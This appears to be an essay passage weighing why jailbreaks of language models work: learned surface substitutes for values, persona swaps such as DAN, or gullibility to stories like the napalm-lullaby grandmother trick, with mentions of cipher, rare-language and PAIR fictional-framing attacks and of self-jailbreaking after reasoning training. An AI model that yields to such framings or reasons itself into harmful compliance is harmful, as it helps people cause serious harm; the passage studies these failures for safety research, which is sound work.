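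An online essay, *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default*, argues that the model never acquired the values developers tried to teach it. Its best argument is that many jailbreaks are crude. Anyone who understood that they shouldn't help people cause serious harm would recognise a nerve agent recipe as harmful even if it were written in Zulu or placed inside a data file. Developers never rewarded such answers, and have had years and strong commercial reasons to prevent them. The essay concludes that models have learned narrow substitutes for the rule against helping people cause serious harm, and that these produce the right refusals only on familiar kinds of prompt.

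In the experiment by Le and colleagues, the model refused nearly all the harmless requests that looked harmful, as we would expect if it had learned to recognise suspicious wording instead of harm. But training on personality statements alone also changed how the model responded to attacks, so it had learned something broader than a list of forbidden requests. A model might also have the right values but fail to apply them to an unfamiliar kind of text. Researchers could test this by asking a model, in the same cipher or rare language as the attack, whether the request is wrong. If it says yes but still answers the request, its moral judgment has carried over to the new kind of text without its tendency to refuse.

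In the comments on the essay, one reader objects that values belong to a character, and that a language model can produce many characters. When a model answers as DAN, the assistant character may still be well-meaning, but a different character is answering. The experiment that held models close to their default persona supports this view. It prevented most of the harmful responses without teaching the models new values, which would be surprising if the assistant had no values to begin with.

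The essay's reply is that safety depends on the model as a whole, and that a decent assistant is little protection if an attacker can easily replace it. That is a good reason for developers to remain concerned, but it doesn't show the explanation is wrong. If the explanation is right, an ethics questionnaire given to the default assistant tests the wrong character for this kind of attack. Researchers would learn more by measuring how easily the model leaves its default persona and how it behaves in the personas it adopts.

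The remaining view is that the assistant is decent but gullible, or in the same reader's words, "still aligned, it's just been conned." In a well-known early jailbreak, the user claimed to miss a late grandmother who used to recite a recipe for napalm as a lullaby. If the story were true, repeating the recipe would do no further harm and might comfort a grieving person. The spammer's lie about his recipients worked similarly.

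*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) provides some support for this. It reports that PAIR often invents a fictional setting, such as a story that calls for news articles someone could later use as fake news, and that the comparison models often failed to recognise the harm behind the fiction. This agrees with the finding that PAIR weakens the harmfulness signal in a model's activations.

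Deception can't explain every jailbreak. The DAN attack leaves the harmfulness signal strong, so the model doesn't seem to be mistaken about what it is helping with. Carefully tuned jailbreaks also usually become much less effective when paraphrased. A person who believed a sad story would probably still believe it if it were reworded, so the exact wording must be part of why these jailbreaks succeed.

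According to *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025), after models are trained to reason about harmless subjects such as mathematics or coding, their own reasoning can lead them to comply with plainly harmful requests, even when no one has tried to deceive them.

Researchers could test whether an assistant was deceived by correcting the false claim halfway through the conversation. An assistant that had only been misled should stop helping once it learns that the grandmother never existed. A model that was speaking as another character, or had never learned to object, would have no reason to stop.
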